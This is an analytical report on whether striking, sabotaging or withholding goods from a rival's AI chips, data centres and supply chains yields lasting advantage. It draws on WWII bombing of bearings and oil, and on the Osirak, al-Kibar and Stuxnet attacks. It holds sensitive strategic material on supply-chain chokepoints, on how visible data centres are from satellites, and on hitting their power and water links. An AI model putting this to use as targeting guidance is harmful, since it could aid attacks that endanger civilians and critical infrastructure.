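# Attacking a rival's chips, data centres and supply chains in AI competition

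## What is attacked, and what would count as lasting advantage

Advanced artificial intelligence depends on specialised chips, the plants that make them, the minerals and machines those plants need, the data centres that house the chips and the power that runs them. Together with the data used to train AI models, these make up AI's enabling infrastructure. States that compete over AI, chiefly the United States and China, mostly try to build more of this infrastructure than their rivals. They can also try to limit a rival's infrastructure by refusing to sell it goods, striking its sites or secretly damaging its equipment. Governments have restricted sales for years, and in 2026 armed attacks reached data centres in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

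An attack may not give the attacker a lasting advantage. A bombed plant can reopen, a buyer cut off by one supplier can find another, and the attacker has losses of its own. This depends largely on how soon the rival can replace what it lost, which varies widely along the supply chain.

### The supply chain of an AI model

An AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. Training runs huge quantities of data through the model and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. Both need computing capacity, or compute, which for advanced models comes from accelerators, chips designed for AI calculations.

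Economists measure how few suppliers control a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index along the supply chain and found that concentration generally rises towards the raw materials.

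| Step | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML (Netherlands), 100% | about 10,000 |
| Leading-edge chip fabrication | Taiwan, 92% | no figure |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest firm, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan), 90% | 8,100 |
| AI accelerators | largest firm, about 86% | no figure |
| Cloud computing | three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
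| Use of leading models | largest firm, 19% | about 1,150 |

Each firm's share changes from quarter to quarter, the figure for model use comes from a single platform that routes requests between models, and the figure for Taiwan's share comes from 2021 research, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any one number. A step in the supply chain is a chokepoint when it has so few suppliers that their refusal to supply would stop every later step.

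Gallium is a metal that refiners recover as a by-product of alumina, the raw material of aluminium. It makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost. If it were a thousandth of that cost, doubling its price would make the chip 0.1 per cent more expensive, which would matter little to chipmakers. A refusal to deliver would matter far more because, as Akimitsu points out, without the input the product cannot be made at any price. The ore is common, but refining capacity outside China is scarce. Other countries can build more, though slowly. China imposed export controls on gallium in August 2023. Two and a half years later, the US Geological Survey (USGS), in *Gallium* (2026), still put China's share of primary production at 99 per cent, and the new projects it listed in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea were only announcements.

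Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines, and the finest circuits need extreme-ultraviolet light, which only ASML's machines provide. One of these machines takes 18 months to build and costs more than $150 million, according to an undated MacroPolo page, though both figures are rough. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, thinks China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

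*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts fewer than 20 plants that make the chips AI needs. Making a single chip takes more than 500 stages over four to six months, according to Microwave Journal's *Chips, Power and Geopolitics*. As a crude estimate from those numbers, a plant that lost its lithography machines and had to wait for newly built ones would ship nothing for about two years, even if the building were ready immediately. It would restart sooner if ASML diverted machines that other customers had ordered, and later if the building were also destroyed. Officials and executives who played through a disruption of Taiwan's chip supply for RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* found that there were generally no good short-term options.

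In advanced packaging, TSMC joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply practically all of that memory. The quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) indicate that memory is now the tightest constraint. Packaging was short in late 2024 and early 2025, but TSMC's expansion eased that shortage during 2025. Memory then ran short, with all three makers effectively sold out and relief unlikely before 2028. An economist at the credit insurer Atradius, quoted in Global Trade Review's *Highly concentrated trade flows pose growing risks to AI supply chain*, calls packaging the tightest constraint, but the estimates are stronger evidence than the remark. On those estimates, no idle capacity elsewhere could replace the output of a memory plant that stopped working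 today.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, the American market leader, will produce 5.9 million finished accelerators in 2026, and Huawei, China's leading designer, 1.5 million. Nvidia's are also much more powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips with the same theoretical computing power), Nvidia's output would be 23 million and Huawei's 880,000.

Operators then install the chips in data centres. The leading systems hold more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and draw as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The largest sites still go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Getting power can take longer. A new American power station typically waits about five years for its grid connection, and a new transmission line can take four to eight years,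 according to figures Akimitsu collected. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) also lists transformers as slow to replace. The grid figures describe new peacetime projects that need all the usual permits, and a government repairing war damage would presumably move faster.

Training data differs from the other targets because its owners can copy it cheaply. Losing one copy does little harm, and the greater danger is a corrupted copy that nobody notices. Daily use, the last step in the chain, is the easiest to replace because about a dozen suppliers compete, and a user who loses access to one model can usually switch to another the same day.

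### Why data centres are hard to hide and defend

The Council on Foreign Relations says large AI data centres are vulnerable because they are big, fixed in place and tightly integrated. The Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates was first planned at ten square miles, whereas an ordinary data centre covers about 100,000 square feet. The Lowy Institute's *When war reaches the cloud, AI becomes a target* notes that such sites need plentiful power and water, which narrows the places to look, and that their cooling units and generators show up on satellite images. One Amazon site in Indiana, built for the AI company Anthropic, draws an estimated 751 megawatts, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*.

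Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a profile of a Chinese data centre site in Inner Mongolia, shows how much an outsider can learn. Analysts worked out when each building came into use from satellite images of turning cooling fans, water vapour and parked cars. They then used company statements and chip data to estimate the site's power (170 megawatts), cost ($6.4 billion) and compute (81,000 H100-equivalents). A hostile intelligence service presumably has better satellite images.

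The big cloud companies prepared for hackers and natural disasters, but *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observes that they never designed their data centres with military threats in mind. Protecting a site the size of a small city against drones and missiles is extremely expensive. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* points out that an attacker can also target the local power, water and data links that a data centre depends on, so guarding the building is not enough.

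A rival could still conceal some of its compute. The 86 sites that Epoch AI tracks hold an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns of secret data centres and training spread over many locations. An attacker could destroy every site on its target list without knowing what fraction of the rival's compute it had destroyed.

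### What a strike does not destroy

A model's weights are a file, so a copy in another city survives the destruction of a data centre. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that after Iran's strikes in the Gulf, most of Amazon's cloud customers resumed work from backups or copies in other regions, but that Amazon could not restore data stored only at two of the damaged sites. A country that lost every copy of its own models could still download a foreign model with published weights. The best such model trails the best closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The gap may differ in other fields, and the country would still need chips to run the model.

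Published methods survive too, and so do trained staff unless the attack kills them or drives them abroad. Staff matter independently of hardware. The Council on Foreign Relations blames Russia's lag in AI on the emigration of its engineers as well as its lack of modern chips. A physical attack mostly removes the capacity to run models and train new ones.

### Withholding, striking and sabotage

A state can withhold goods through an export control, a law that bans the sale of certain products to certain foreign buyers or requires a licence for it. It can strike a site openly with bombs, missiles or drones. It can also use covert sabotage, secret damage that it hopes will look like a fault or won't be traced to it. A 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would have states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

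Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia, an American national laboratory, instead separate direct kinetic action from everything indirect, from cyber operations to economic coercion and diplomacy, in a model described by Help Net Security. The indirect group is too broad for judging advantage, because it covers both an export ban, which is public and which the government behind it can lift, and an intrusion into a cooling system, which leaves less evidence of who acted and may draw no retaliation until the victim finds the cause. The model is also qualitative, with no numerical simulation so far, so it can list the means of attack but not rank them.

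The methods also differ in whether they reduce stock, the equipment a country already has, or flow, the equipment it makes or receives each year. Sabotage can reduce either. An export control cuts the flow but does not remove chips already delivered, while a strike on a data centre destroys stock but leaves the chip plants running.

### Delay and lasting advantage

Delay is how long an attack postpones what the rival would otherwise have achieved. A lasting advantage is a gain over the rival, after subtracting what the attacker spent and lost, that remains once the rival has repaired or replaced what was damaged, or adapted. An attack may well cause delay without bringing a lasting advantage. It can also backfire, leaving the attacker worse off than if it had not attacked.

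Two calculations give a feel for the sizes involved. They are illustrations and not forecasts. Suppose first that a country's compute grows by a factor *g* each year and an attack destroys a fraction *f* of it. The country is back at its old level after *t* years, when (1 − *f*) × *g*^*t* = 1, which gives

*t* = ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / ln(*g*).

With half the compute destroyed (*f* = 0.5) and growth of 2.5 times a year, *t* is 0.76 years, or about nine months. Destroying a tenth sets the rival back six weeks, and destroying nine-tenths, two and a half years. The growth rate is realistic, if a little low. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and its *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reports that the world's total stock tripled in 2025. If compute triples each year, losing half sets the rival back seven and a half months.

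The formula assumes that growth resumes from whatever is left, as though the lost chips would have produced the next ones, so the rival stays nine months behind its old path for good. But a strike on data centres does not damage the chip plants. If deliveries continue on their original, rising schedule, the rival regains its old level in about five months, and its lag behind its old path shrinks to three months after one year and to one month after two years. By the same arithmetic, a country that lost its entire stock would regain its old level in nine months, provided it had somewhere to put the new chips.

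The second calculation therefore compares losses with deliveries. If a country with a million accelerators loses half of them, the loss equals six months of deliveries if it receives a million a year, but five years if it receives 100,000. The same strike can therefore do minor or severe harm, depending on whether the victim can still buy or make chips, and withholding goods can make the effects last much longer. Huawei's chip output is an example of a supply at risk. At its 2026 rate, Huawei would replace 500,000 chips in four months, but Epoch AI expects it to use up its stockpile of foreign memory this year, and with only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

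Buildings can take longer to replace than chips. The compute at Huawei's Horinger site equals about five weeks of the company's 2026 output, while each building there has taken about two years. Spare space elsewhere may not be usable, because racks that draw more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling and, as Help Net Security explains, older data centres cannot run them without rebuilding.

Both calculations leave out substitution, in which the rival replaces a lost input with another source, changes the design or uses the input more economically. According to Epoch AI, Huawei, which is short of high-bandwidth memory, appears to have designed one of its 2026 chips around slower memory and aimed it at the part of inference that suffers least from the change. The calculations also leave out progress in algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance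 has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level, so the chips that survive an attack can do more work each year.

Counting only the delay to the rival leaves out the attacker's own losses, which can come from lost sales, retaliation against its data centres or damage to suppliers that both sides use. If an attack delays the rival by nine months but retaliation sets the attacker back by six, the attacker gains a net three months. Shared suppliers make such losses hard to avoid. China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, but the United States is still exposed. A third country that stayed out of the conflict may also gain customers or engineers.

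The same questions therefore apply to each case below. What did the attacker hit, and how fast did the rival replace it? What did the attacker spend or lose, and who else gained or lost?

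## Allied bombing of German ball bearings and oil, 1943 to 1945

During the Second World War, American and British bombers attacked Germany's ball-bearing factories and later its fuel plants. Planners thought the whole war economy depended on both. The loss of bearings had little effect on arms production, but the loss of fuel grounded aircraft and stranded tanks. The two campaigns are useful to compare because they began within a year of each other and hit the same economy.

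### Why planners chose ball bearings

The belief that a modern economy would stop working if it lost one part predates bomber aircraft. *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy* (Harrison, 2020) finds it in the work of the banker Ivan Bloch, who argued in 1899 that war would break the long supply chains of industrial countries and starve their people. American planners of the 1940s had a more exact version, which *War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth, 2025) traces to Wassily Leontief, an economist at the Office of Strategic Services, the US wartime intelligence agency. Leontief studied what each industry buys from every other. Planners following this approach looked for goods needed for many different weapons.

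In its simplest form, the approach assumes that every product uses its inputs in fixed proportions. Output *Y* is then

*Y* = min(*x*₁/*a*₁, *x*₂/*a*₂, …),

where each *x* is the available amount of an input and each *a* is the amount that one unit of the product needs. The scarcest input sets the limit. If bearings are already the scarcest input and a third of them disappear, a third of the engines disappear too, however much steel and labour is left over.

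Bearings let the moving parts of engines, vehicles and machine tools turn with little friction. About half of Germany's bearings came from plants around the town of Schweinfurt. In June 1943 the Allies made the German aircraft industry their first bombing priority and added bearings as a complementary target. The Americans would attack by day, because crews could not find targets smaller than a town at night.

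### The Schweinfurt raids

The main evidence comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), whose staff inspected several hundred German plants, cities and areas, collected company and government records and interrogated surviving leaders. On 17 August 1943, 200 B-17 bombers attacked Schweinfurt and 36 were lost. Bearing production there in September was 35 per cent of its pre-raid level. On 14 October, 228 bombers attacked again, flying beyond the range of their fighter escorts. The Americans lost 62 bombers, more than a quarter of the force, to German fighters and anti-aircraft guns, which damaged another 138. The Americans suspended deep raids without escorts and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

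If Schweinfurt made half of Germany's bearings and lost 65 per cent of its output, while the other plants produced as much as before, Germany lost about a third of its supply. By this rough estimate, about two-thirds was left even after a successful raid.

By the autumn of 1944 bearing production had returned to its earlier level, despite further attacks. The Bombing Survey found no evidence that the raids had "any measurable effect on essential war production". John Kenneth Galbraith, the economist who directed the survey's work on overall effects, later said in Outlook India that the attacks on bearing and aircraft plants were "sadly useless".

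### How Germany coped

Germany had large stocks of bearings, which kept factories supplied while slower measures took effect. The government appointed a commissioner with unlimited priority for men and materials, and he began to disperse the industry. The bombs had damaged buildings much more than the machines inside them, so much of the equipment was still usable. Designers switched to other types of bearing wherever they could. Germany also imported bearings from neutral Sweden, though the Bombing Survey does not list these imports among its reasons for the recovery.

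To disperse production, Germany relocated 4,100 factories across all industries in the year to November 1944. This used more than 70 per cent of its available construction materials, according to Harrison and Voth. The new sites were less efficient and relied more on the railways. German sources blamed dispersal for the loss of up to half the potential output of Messerschmitt fighters between the summer of 1943 and early 1944. Bombing factories therefore hurt German production in ways that the recovery in bearing output does not show. However, Germany relocated factories in response to the whole air campaign, so the Schweinfurt raids were responsible for only part of this damage.

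Some Germans thought bearings had been a good target. In a 1945 interrogation reprinted in EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022), a speaker who appears to be Albert Speer, the armaments minister, says that attacks on the chemical industry could have left Germany defenceless and that bearings and power stations were targets of the same kind. Another answer, in EUCMH's *The Effects of Allied Bombing of Germany* (2022), attributes delays to jet aircraft to shortages of fuel, bearings and some metal parts. These are recollections by defeated officials, and the Bombing Survey attributed the jet delays mainly to the air force's slowness to see the value of jets and to Hitler's order to convert one model into a fighter-bomber. Still, the first speaker may have been right about what repeated attacks could have done, because the production records cover only the raids the Allies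 actually flew, with a four-month gap in which Germany could repair the damage.

### The oil campaign

Germany had little oil of its own and made much of its fuel from coal, in 13 synthetic plants and three smaller ones that opened in 1944. These supplied practically all its aviation petrol. Oilfields in Romania and Hungary provided about a quarter of its liquid fuel in 1943, but Soviet troops occupied the Romanian fields in August 1944. American bombers first struck the synthetic plants on 12 May 1944, returned on 28 May and began the main campaign after the Normandy landings in June. The Bombing Survey gives these figures for output:

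| Period | All synthetic fuel, tons a month | Synthetic aviation petrol, tons a month |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attacks | 316,000 | 175,000 |
| June 1944 | 107,000 | no figure |
| July 1944 | no figure | 30,000 |
| September 1944 | 17,000 | 5,000 |

Aviation petrol output fell by 97 per cent in five months. It recovered a little in November and December but never came near its old level.

Germany tried the same remedies as at Schweinfurt. Another commissioner, Edmund Geilenberg, had up to 350,000 men repairing plants, dispersing them and digging underground replacements. But synthetic fuel plants were huge and interconnected, so engineers could not easily split them into smaller units, and the underground plants were still unfinished when the war ended.

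The Germans repaired their existing plants surprisingly quickly. Leuna, the largest, shut down after the attack of 12 May and was partly working again about ten days later. Bombers hit it again on 28 May, but it had recovered to 75 per cent of capacity by early July. After another attack on 7 July, production restarted within two days. Only the raids from late July to early October kept it closed for long, and it restarted a week after the last of them. Leuna's output averaged 9 per cent of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. Keeping it that low took 22 attacks, 6,552 bomber flights and 18,328 tons of bombs.

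Schweinfurt was also attacked 22 times over the whole war, according to WW2DB's *Schweinfurt Ball Bearing Factories*, so the number of raids does not explain the difference. Their timing matters more, because the Allies usually returned to Leuna before repair crews had finished but left Schweinfurt alone for four months after October 1943. They also dropped more bombs on Leuna. Estimates of the tonnage dropped on the bearing target range from 7,933 to about 12,000.

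The Allies could keep returning because they had largely won control of the air. Long-range P-51 fighters, which arrived in December 1943, escorted the bombers deep into Germany and shot down German fighters faster than Germany could train new pilots. Harrison and Voth show that Britain's bomber force dropped barely 50 tons of bombs for every aircraft it lost during most of 1941 and 1942, but almost 500 tons in the autumn of 1944. Fuel shortages then reduced German pilot training further, which presumably made later raids safer still.

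Germany's fuel stocks delayed the effects of the bombing but did not prevent them. From May 1944 Germany consumed more oil than it produced, and within six months it had practically exhausted its reserves. Its Ardennes offensive that December relied on capturing Allied fuel, and many tank units were lost when they ran out of fuel. Early in 1945 it massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula against the Soviet army, which overran them after they ran out of petrol.

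The plants also produced much of Germany's nitrogen, which goes into both fertiliser and explosives. Monthly nitrogen output fell from about 75,000 tons to 20,000 during 1944. The government at first protected ammunition production by cutting agriculture's share of the nitrogen, which eventually fell from 54 per cent to zero. Once there was no more to take from agriculture, explosives output fell and factories began padding shells with rock salt. The bombing also disrupted synthetic rubber production, because the largest rubber plant used hydrogen from Leuna.

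How much of this was due to bombing the fuel plants is disputed. Harrison reports that the American survey thought the Allies should have attacked oil earlier and more often, while the British survey thought the bombing of railways was decisive in the final collapse of fuel supplies, because trains carried both the plants' inputs and the finished fuel. The British team had a good statistical case that bombing disrupted rail traffic, since shipments fell in the 23 railway districts that the Allies attacked and held up in the eight that they did not. However, the British survey's lead author had advocated bombing railways during the war. The dates also favour the American view of the first few months, since rail shipments began to drop sharply only in August, by which time aviation petrol output had fallen by more than four-fifths. Damage to the railways may well explain why Germany could not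 recover later or distribute the fuel it had.

Harrison also says that repeated bombing could have stopped the rebuilding, but that the Allies did not try it. This is hard to reconcile with what happened at Leuna, although more frequent raids might have kept the plant shut for longer.

### Olson's substitution argument

In 1962 the American economist Mancur Olson argued, according to VoxEU's summary, that attacks on supposedly vital industries often disappointed because planners confused essential goods with essential uses. Many German machines had ball bearings where plain ones would have done. When ball bearings became scarce, manufacturers could save them for the machines that needed them, while the government moved labour and capital from less important work into rebuilding. The attacks still did harm, but mostly to other parts of the economy. Olson therefore criticised methods of choosing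 targets that assumed industries used inputs in fixed proportions, because they ruled out substitution, the response that mattered most.

Suppose essential uses take a share *e* of the normal supply and an attack removes a share *f*. If the government can direct what remains to the essential uses, they run short only when *f* is greater than 1 − *e*. On the rough estimate above, the first Schweinfurt raid removed a third of Germany's bearings, so it would have hurt arms production only if essential uses took more than two-thirds of them. The oil campaign removed 97 per cent of synthetic aviation petrol. Once stocks ran out, that loss would have hurt the air force even if only a tenth of its flying had been essential.

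Olson thought disruption was ineffective mainly when the economy was rich enough to have many inessential uses and when some supply continued, and he gave German oil as a case that went beyond the limits of substitution. Harrison doubts that oil was an exception. Germany had built its synthetic plants before the war as a substitute for the oil imports it expected a blockade to stop, so by 1944 it had already used its best alternative. The nitrogen figures fit Olson's account well, since farms absorbed the shortage until they had no nitrogen left to give up.

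Evidence from British raids on whole towns supports the same conclusion. The British survey compared 21 heavily bombed towns with 14 that were largely unscathed. Total output in the bombed towns was 13.7 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, but war production was only 6 per cent lower. Civilians bore most of the loss. The comparison leaves out damage that spread to other towns, so it probably understates the total loss.

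The cases do not prove that attacking oil alone would have defeated Germany. Leuna's early recoveries suggest that the plants would have resumed production within weeks or months if the bombing had stopped. Allied armies occupied Germany before that could happen. Harrison concludes more generally that attacks on an economy work alongside fighting but rarely replace it, because an enemy with time can adapt.

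### Chips and data centres compared with bearings and oil

The campaigns suggest that attacking a rival's supply of a product works best when the attack removes nearly all of it, the rival has already used its easy substitutes, the attacker can strike again faster than the rival can make repairs, and the rival needs the product immediately.

Like Leuna, an advanced chip plant is very hard to break up and move, and it may be harder to repair. Schweinfurt's machine tools often survived the bombs, but a lithography machine is likely to be more delicate and is slow to replace. Modern weapons are also far more accurate. Only about a fifth of the bombs that American crews aimed at precision targets in Europe fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. An attacker today could do similar damage with far fewer flights, and one successful strike on a chip plant might cause as much delay as 22 raids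 did at Leuna.

The delay would take longer to have an effect, however. Petrol is used up when it burns, but an accelerator keeps working for years, so a country that lost its chip plants could go on using the chips it had. Strikes on data centres are more comparable to the attacks on bearings, because computing has many uses and a government could move accelerators from consumer services to its military or its most important training runs. Cloud customers can also move work between sites much more easily than a country can move a fuel plant, and many did so after the 2026 strikes in the Gulf.

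The Allies could attack Leuna for almost a year because they were already at war and controlled the sky. A state that sabotages a rival in peacetime may get only one attempt before the rival improves its defences or retaliates, and it has no invading army to exploit a few months' delay.

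## Attacks on the Iraqi and Iranian nuclear programmes

Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's main uranium plant around 2009 and 2010 and bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These were preventive attacks, which a state makes because it expects its rival to grow stronger. They are the closest precedents for attacking a rival's AI projects, because the attackers wanted to deny their rivals a technology they thought decisive and had no army ready to follow up. Syria's programme seems to have ended, but Iraq's grew after the 1981 raid and Iran's grew after the sabotage.

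### Osirak, 1981

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor called Osirak. Iraq had asked for a different type, which would have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor before it started operating. The attack lasted less than two minutes and Israel had no casualties. It killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann.

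Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, formerly of the US National Security Council, thought it had kept Iraq from having a bomb during the 1991 Gulf War. Dan Reiter disputes both claims in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). He argues first that the reactor was a poor source of plutonium. Estimates of its potential output varied eightfold, as the table shows. The last column gives the time needed to make five kilograms, the minimum for even a sophisticated bomb.

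| Who made the estimate | Plutonium a year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi programme | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |

Iraq might have needed more than five kilograms, and these times apply only if nobody intervened. French technicians worked at the reactor every day, and international inspectors would have visited every two to four weeks. Making enough plutonium for a single bomb would have required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool, as well as extra fuel, which France supplied and could have withheld. France was already planning to switch Iraq to a fuel less suited to making plutonium.

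Critics of the inspections had some evidence. In 1980 Iraq kept inspectors out for several months, claiming that an Iranian air raid had made the site unsafe, and a wartime blackout could have made any cameras useless. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed throughout and that inspectors later accounted for all the fuel. He also relies on former Iraqi scientists, who are imperfect witnesses. One of them, Khidhir Hamza, wrote in 1998 that the Iraqis had believed they could evade inspections, but said in 2003 that it had been difficult to cheat with that reactor.

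Three months after the raid, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him to build a bomb in secret. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Modern War Institute reports a tenfold increase in staff and funding at Iraq's main nuclear site. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the loss of Osirak while the new work went on elsewhere. The Soviet KGB taught Iraq how to disguise and disperse its plants.

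Reiter thinks Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979, before Israel's raid on Osirak. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a historian of Iraq's programme, concludes from newer Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Her 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq meant to use Osirak to gain expertise in case it later acquired a better reactor that was not subject to inspection. If she is right, Israel destroyed a reactor that was still years away from producing a weapon and gave Iraq a reason to want one sooner.

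She accepts that the raid also slowed Iraq down by forcing it to enrich uranium, which was harder and took longer than making plutonium. Jeremy Tamsett makes the main defence of the raid on this basis, arguing that enrichment proved too difficult and Iraq had no bomb by 1991. But by August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge (a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium) and planned to build 1,000. The former weapons inspector David Albright estimated that it would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995. Reiter adds that Iraq had not finished designing the weapon itself, so it would probably have had no bomb in 1991 even with Osirak intact.

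The raid may not explain all of the programme's growth. Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s, and the Iranian revolution had already increased Iraq's interest in a bomb. Still, Jafar's return so soon afterwards suggests that the raid mattered a good deal. The Duelfer Report, an American investigation quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), similarly found that losing the reactor and failing to replace it compelled Iraq to pursue a more secret enrichment programme by the mid-1980s.

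Iraq's programme ended because Saddam invaded Kuwait, which led to the 1991 war and then years of inspections and sanctions. Israel could not have counted on that in 1981. Scott Silverstone, a professor at West Point, uses Osirak as an example of what he calls the preventive war paradox, in which a successful attack leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

### Syria's reactor and other attacks

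In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. North Korea was helping to build the reactor, which had not yet started operating. Israel's prime minister had first asked George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused, because he expected severe "blowback" from bombing a country without warning. But few leaders condemned Israel after the strike, Fuhrmann notes. Syria bulldozed what was left of the site, apparently to prevent inspectors from learning more about it.

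There is no public evidence that Syria rebuilt the reactor, so this attack is the best candidate for a lasting success. However, the target was unusually easy because Syria had one main site and needed foreign help to build it. Civil war also broke out in 2011, so it is hard to know whether Syria would have tried again had it stayed at peace.

Fuhrmann and his colleague Sarah Kreps began collecting such cases after the Syrian raid. They compared 16 peacetime and wartime attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, and asked whether each had delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. The peacetime attacks caused only modest delays. The wartime attacks were less effective, often because the bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. Their summary of this work, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), counts only two peacetime strikes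 since 1941, Osirak and al-Kibar. Two cases are too few to predict the result of another attack, especially when historians disagree about one of them.

Some wartime attacks did delay a nuclear programme. In November 1943 Allied bombing set back production by a few months at a Norwegian heavy-water plant that Germany's nuclear research depended on. When Germany then tried to move the heavy water out of Norway, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it. In January 1993 American cruise missiles hit an Iraqi enrichment plant that had survived the Gulf War, significantly curtailing Iraq's use of one enrichment method. During the Gulf War, American bombers did not attack some Iraqi facilities because the United States did not know about them.

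Fuhrmann and Kreps attribute Israel's results partly to Iraq and Syria each having concentrated their facilities in one place. A raid can also make foreign suppliers less willing to help, as when France declined to rebuild Osirak. Fuhrmann and Kreps argued in 2012 that Iran was different because it had spread out its facilities, might have secret ones, depended less on foreign suppliers and had enough trained people to rebuild fairly quickly. They also found that attacks delayed nuclear programmes when the attacker struck long before the target could build a bomb, which is when an attack is hardest to justify under international law.

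Braut-Hegghammer expects the target's resolve to depend on how advanced its programme is. A government that has barely started may decide that rebuilding costs too much. One that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, has already invested heavily, and has influential people with a stake in continuing. She offers this only as a plausible hypothesis, because the long-term outcome also depends on the threats the target faces from other states. She named Iran as a country that might acquire a weapon sooner if attacked, because it could already produce the material for a bomb but its leaders did not seem to agree on building one.

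### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malware that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, until security researchers discovered it in 2010. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) attributes it mainly to the United States and Israel. President Bush had wanted an alternative to diplomacy and to supporting an Israeli air strike. The malware made centrifuges fail while the control room displayed normal readings, so the plant's managers blamed human error.

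Iran lost roughly 1,000 of about 9,000 centrifuges, though Aanonsen cites estimates of more than 1,000. As a rough illustration, if the plant's output had fallen by a ninth for a year, Iran would have lost about six weeks of production. The actual loss was larger if staff shut down undamaged machines to look for the fault, and smaller if Iran had spares ready.

Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium rose from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute, an average gain of nearly 1,500 kilograms a year. The institute suggests that the cyberattacks spurred Iran to produce more. The figures show that Stuxnet did not stop enrichment, but Iran might have expanded just as fast without it, and a dip in 2009 or 2010 might not be visible in a five-year total.

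The political scientist Jon Lindsay thought Stuxnet had at best slowed enrichment temporarily. In *A Cyber Disagreement*, an exchange of letters with Kello, he attributes the small effect to the need for secrecy. The attackers feared discovery, so they designed the malware to make enrichment less efficient rather than cause a catastrophic breakdown. The Bush administration had reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme, on top of what its intelligence agencies had already spent on staff and expertise. Once Stuxnet was public, security experts around the world gave Iran free advice and software fixes. Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) concludes that cyberattacks can slightly increase the power of strong states over weaker ones.

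Ivanka Barzashka was more sceptical in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013). She analysed data from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, and called the evidence that Stuxnet had any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". She thought Iran may even have gained from the attack. The malware exposed weaknesses that Iran might otherwise have missed, and Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) reports that the number of centrifuges rose after Stuxnet was discovered. Iran could also expand its programme while other governments thought it had suffered a setback.

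Lindsay and Barzashka agree that any delay was small. Barzashka's claim of a net benefit is harder to establish, because it depends on how fast Iran would have expanded without the attack. She makes a better case that the timing was poor. In a passage quoted by Firstpost, she argues that a cyberattack could have gained valuable time if Iran had begun producing weapons-grade material, but Iran was not about to do so in 2009 and 2010. The attackers therefore revealed their method before they needed the delay.

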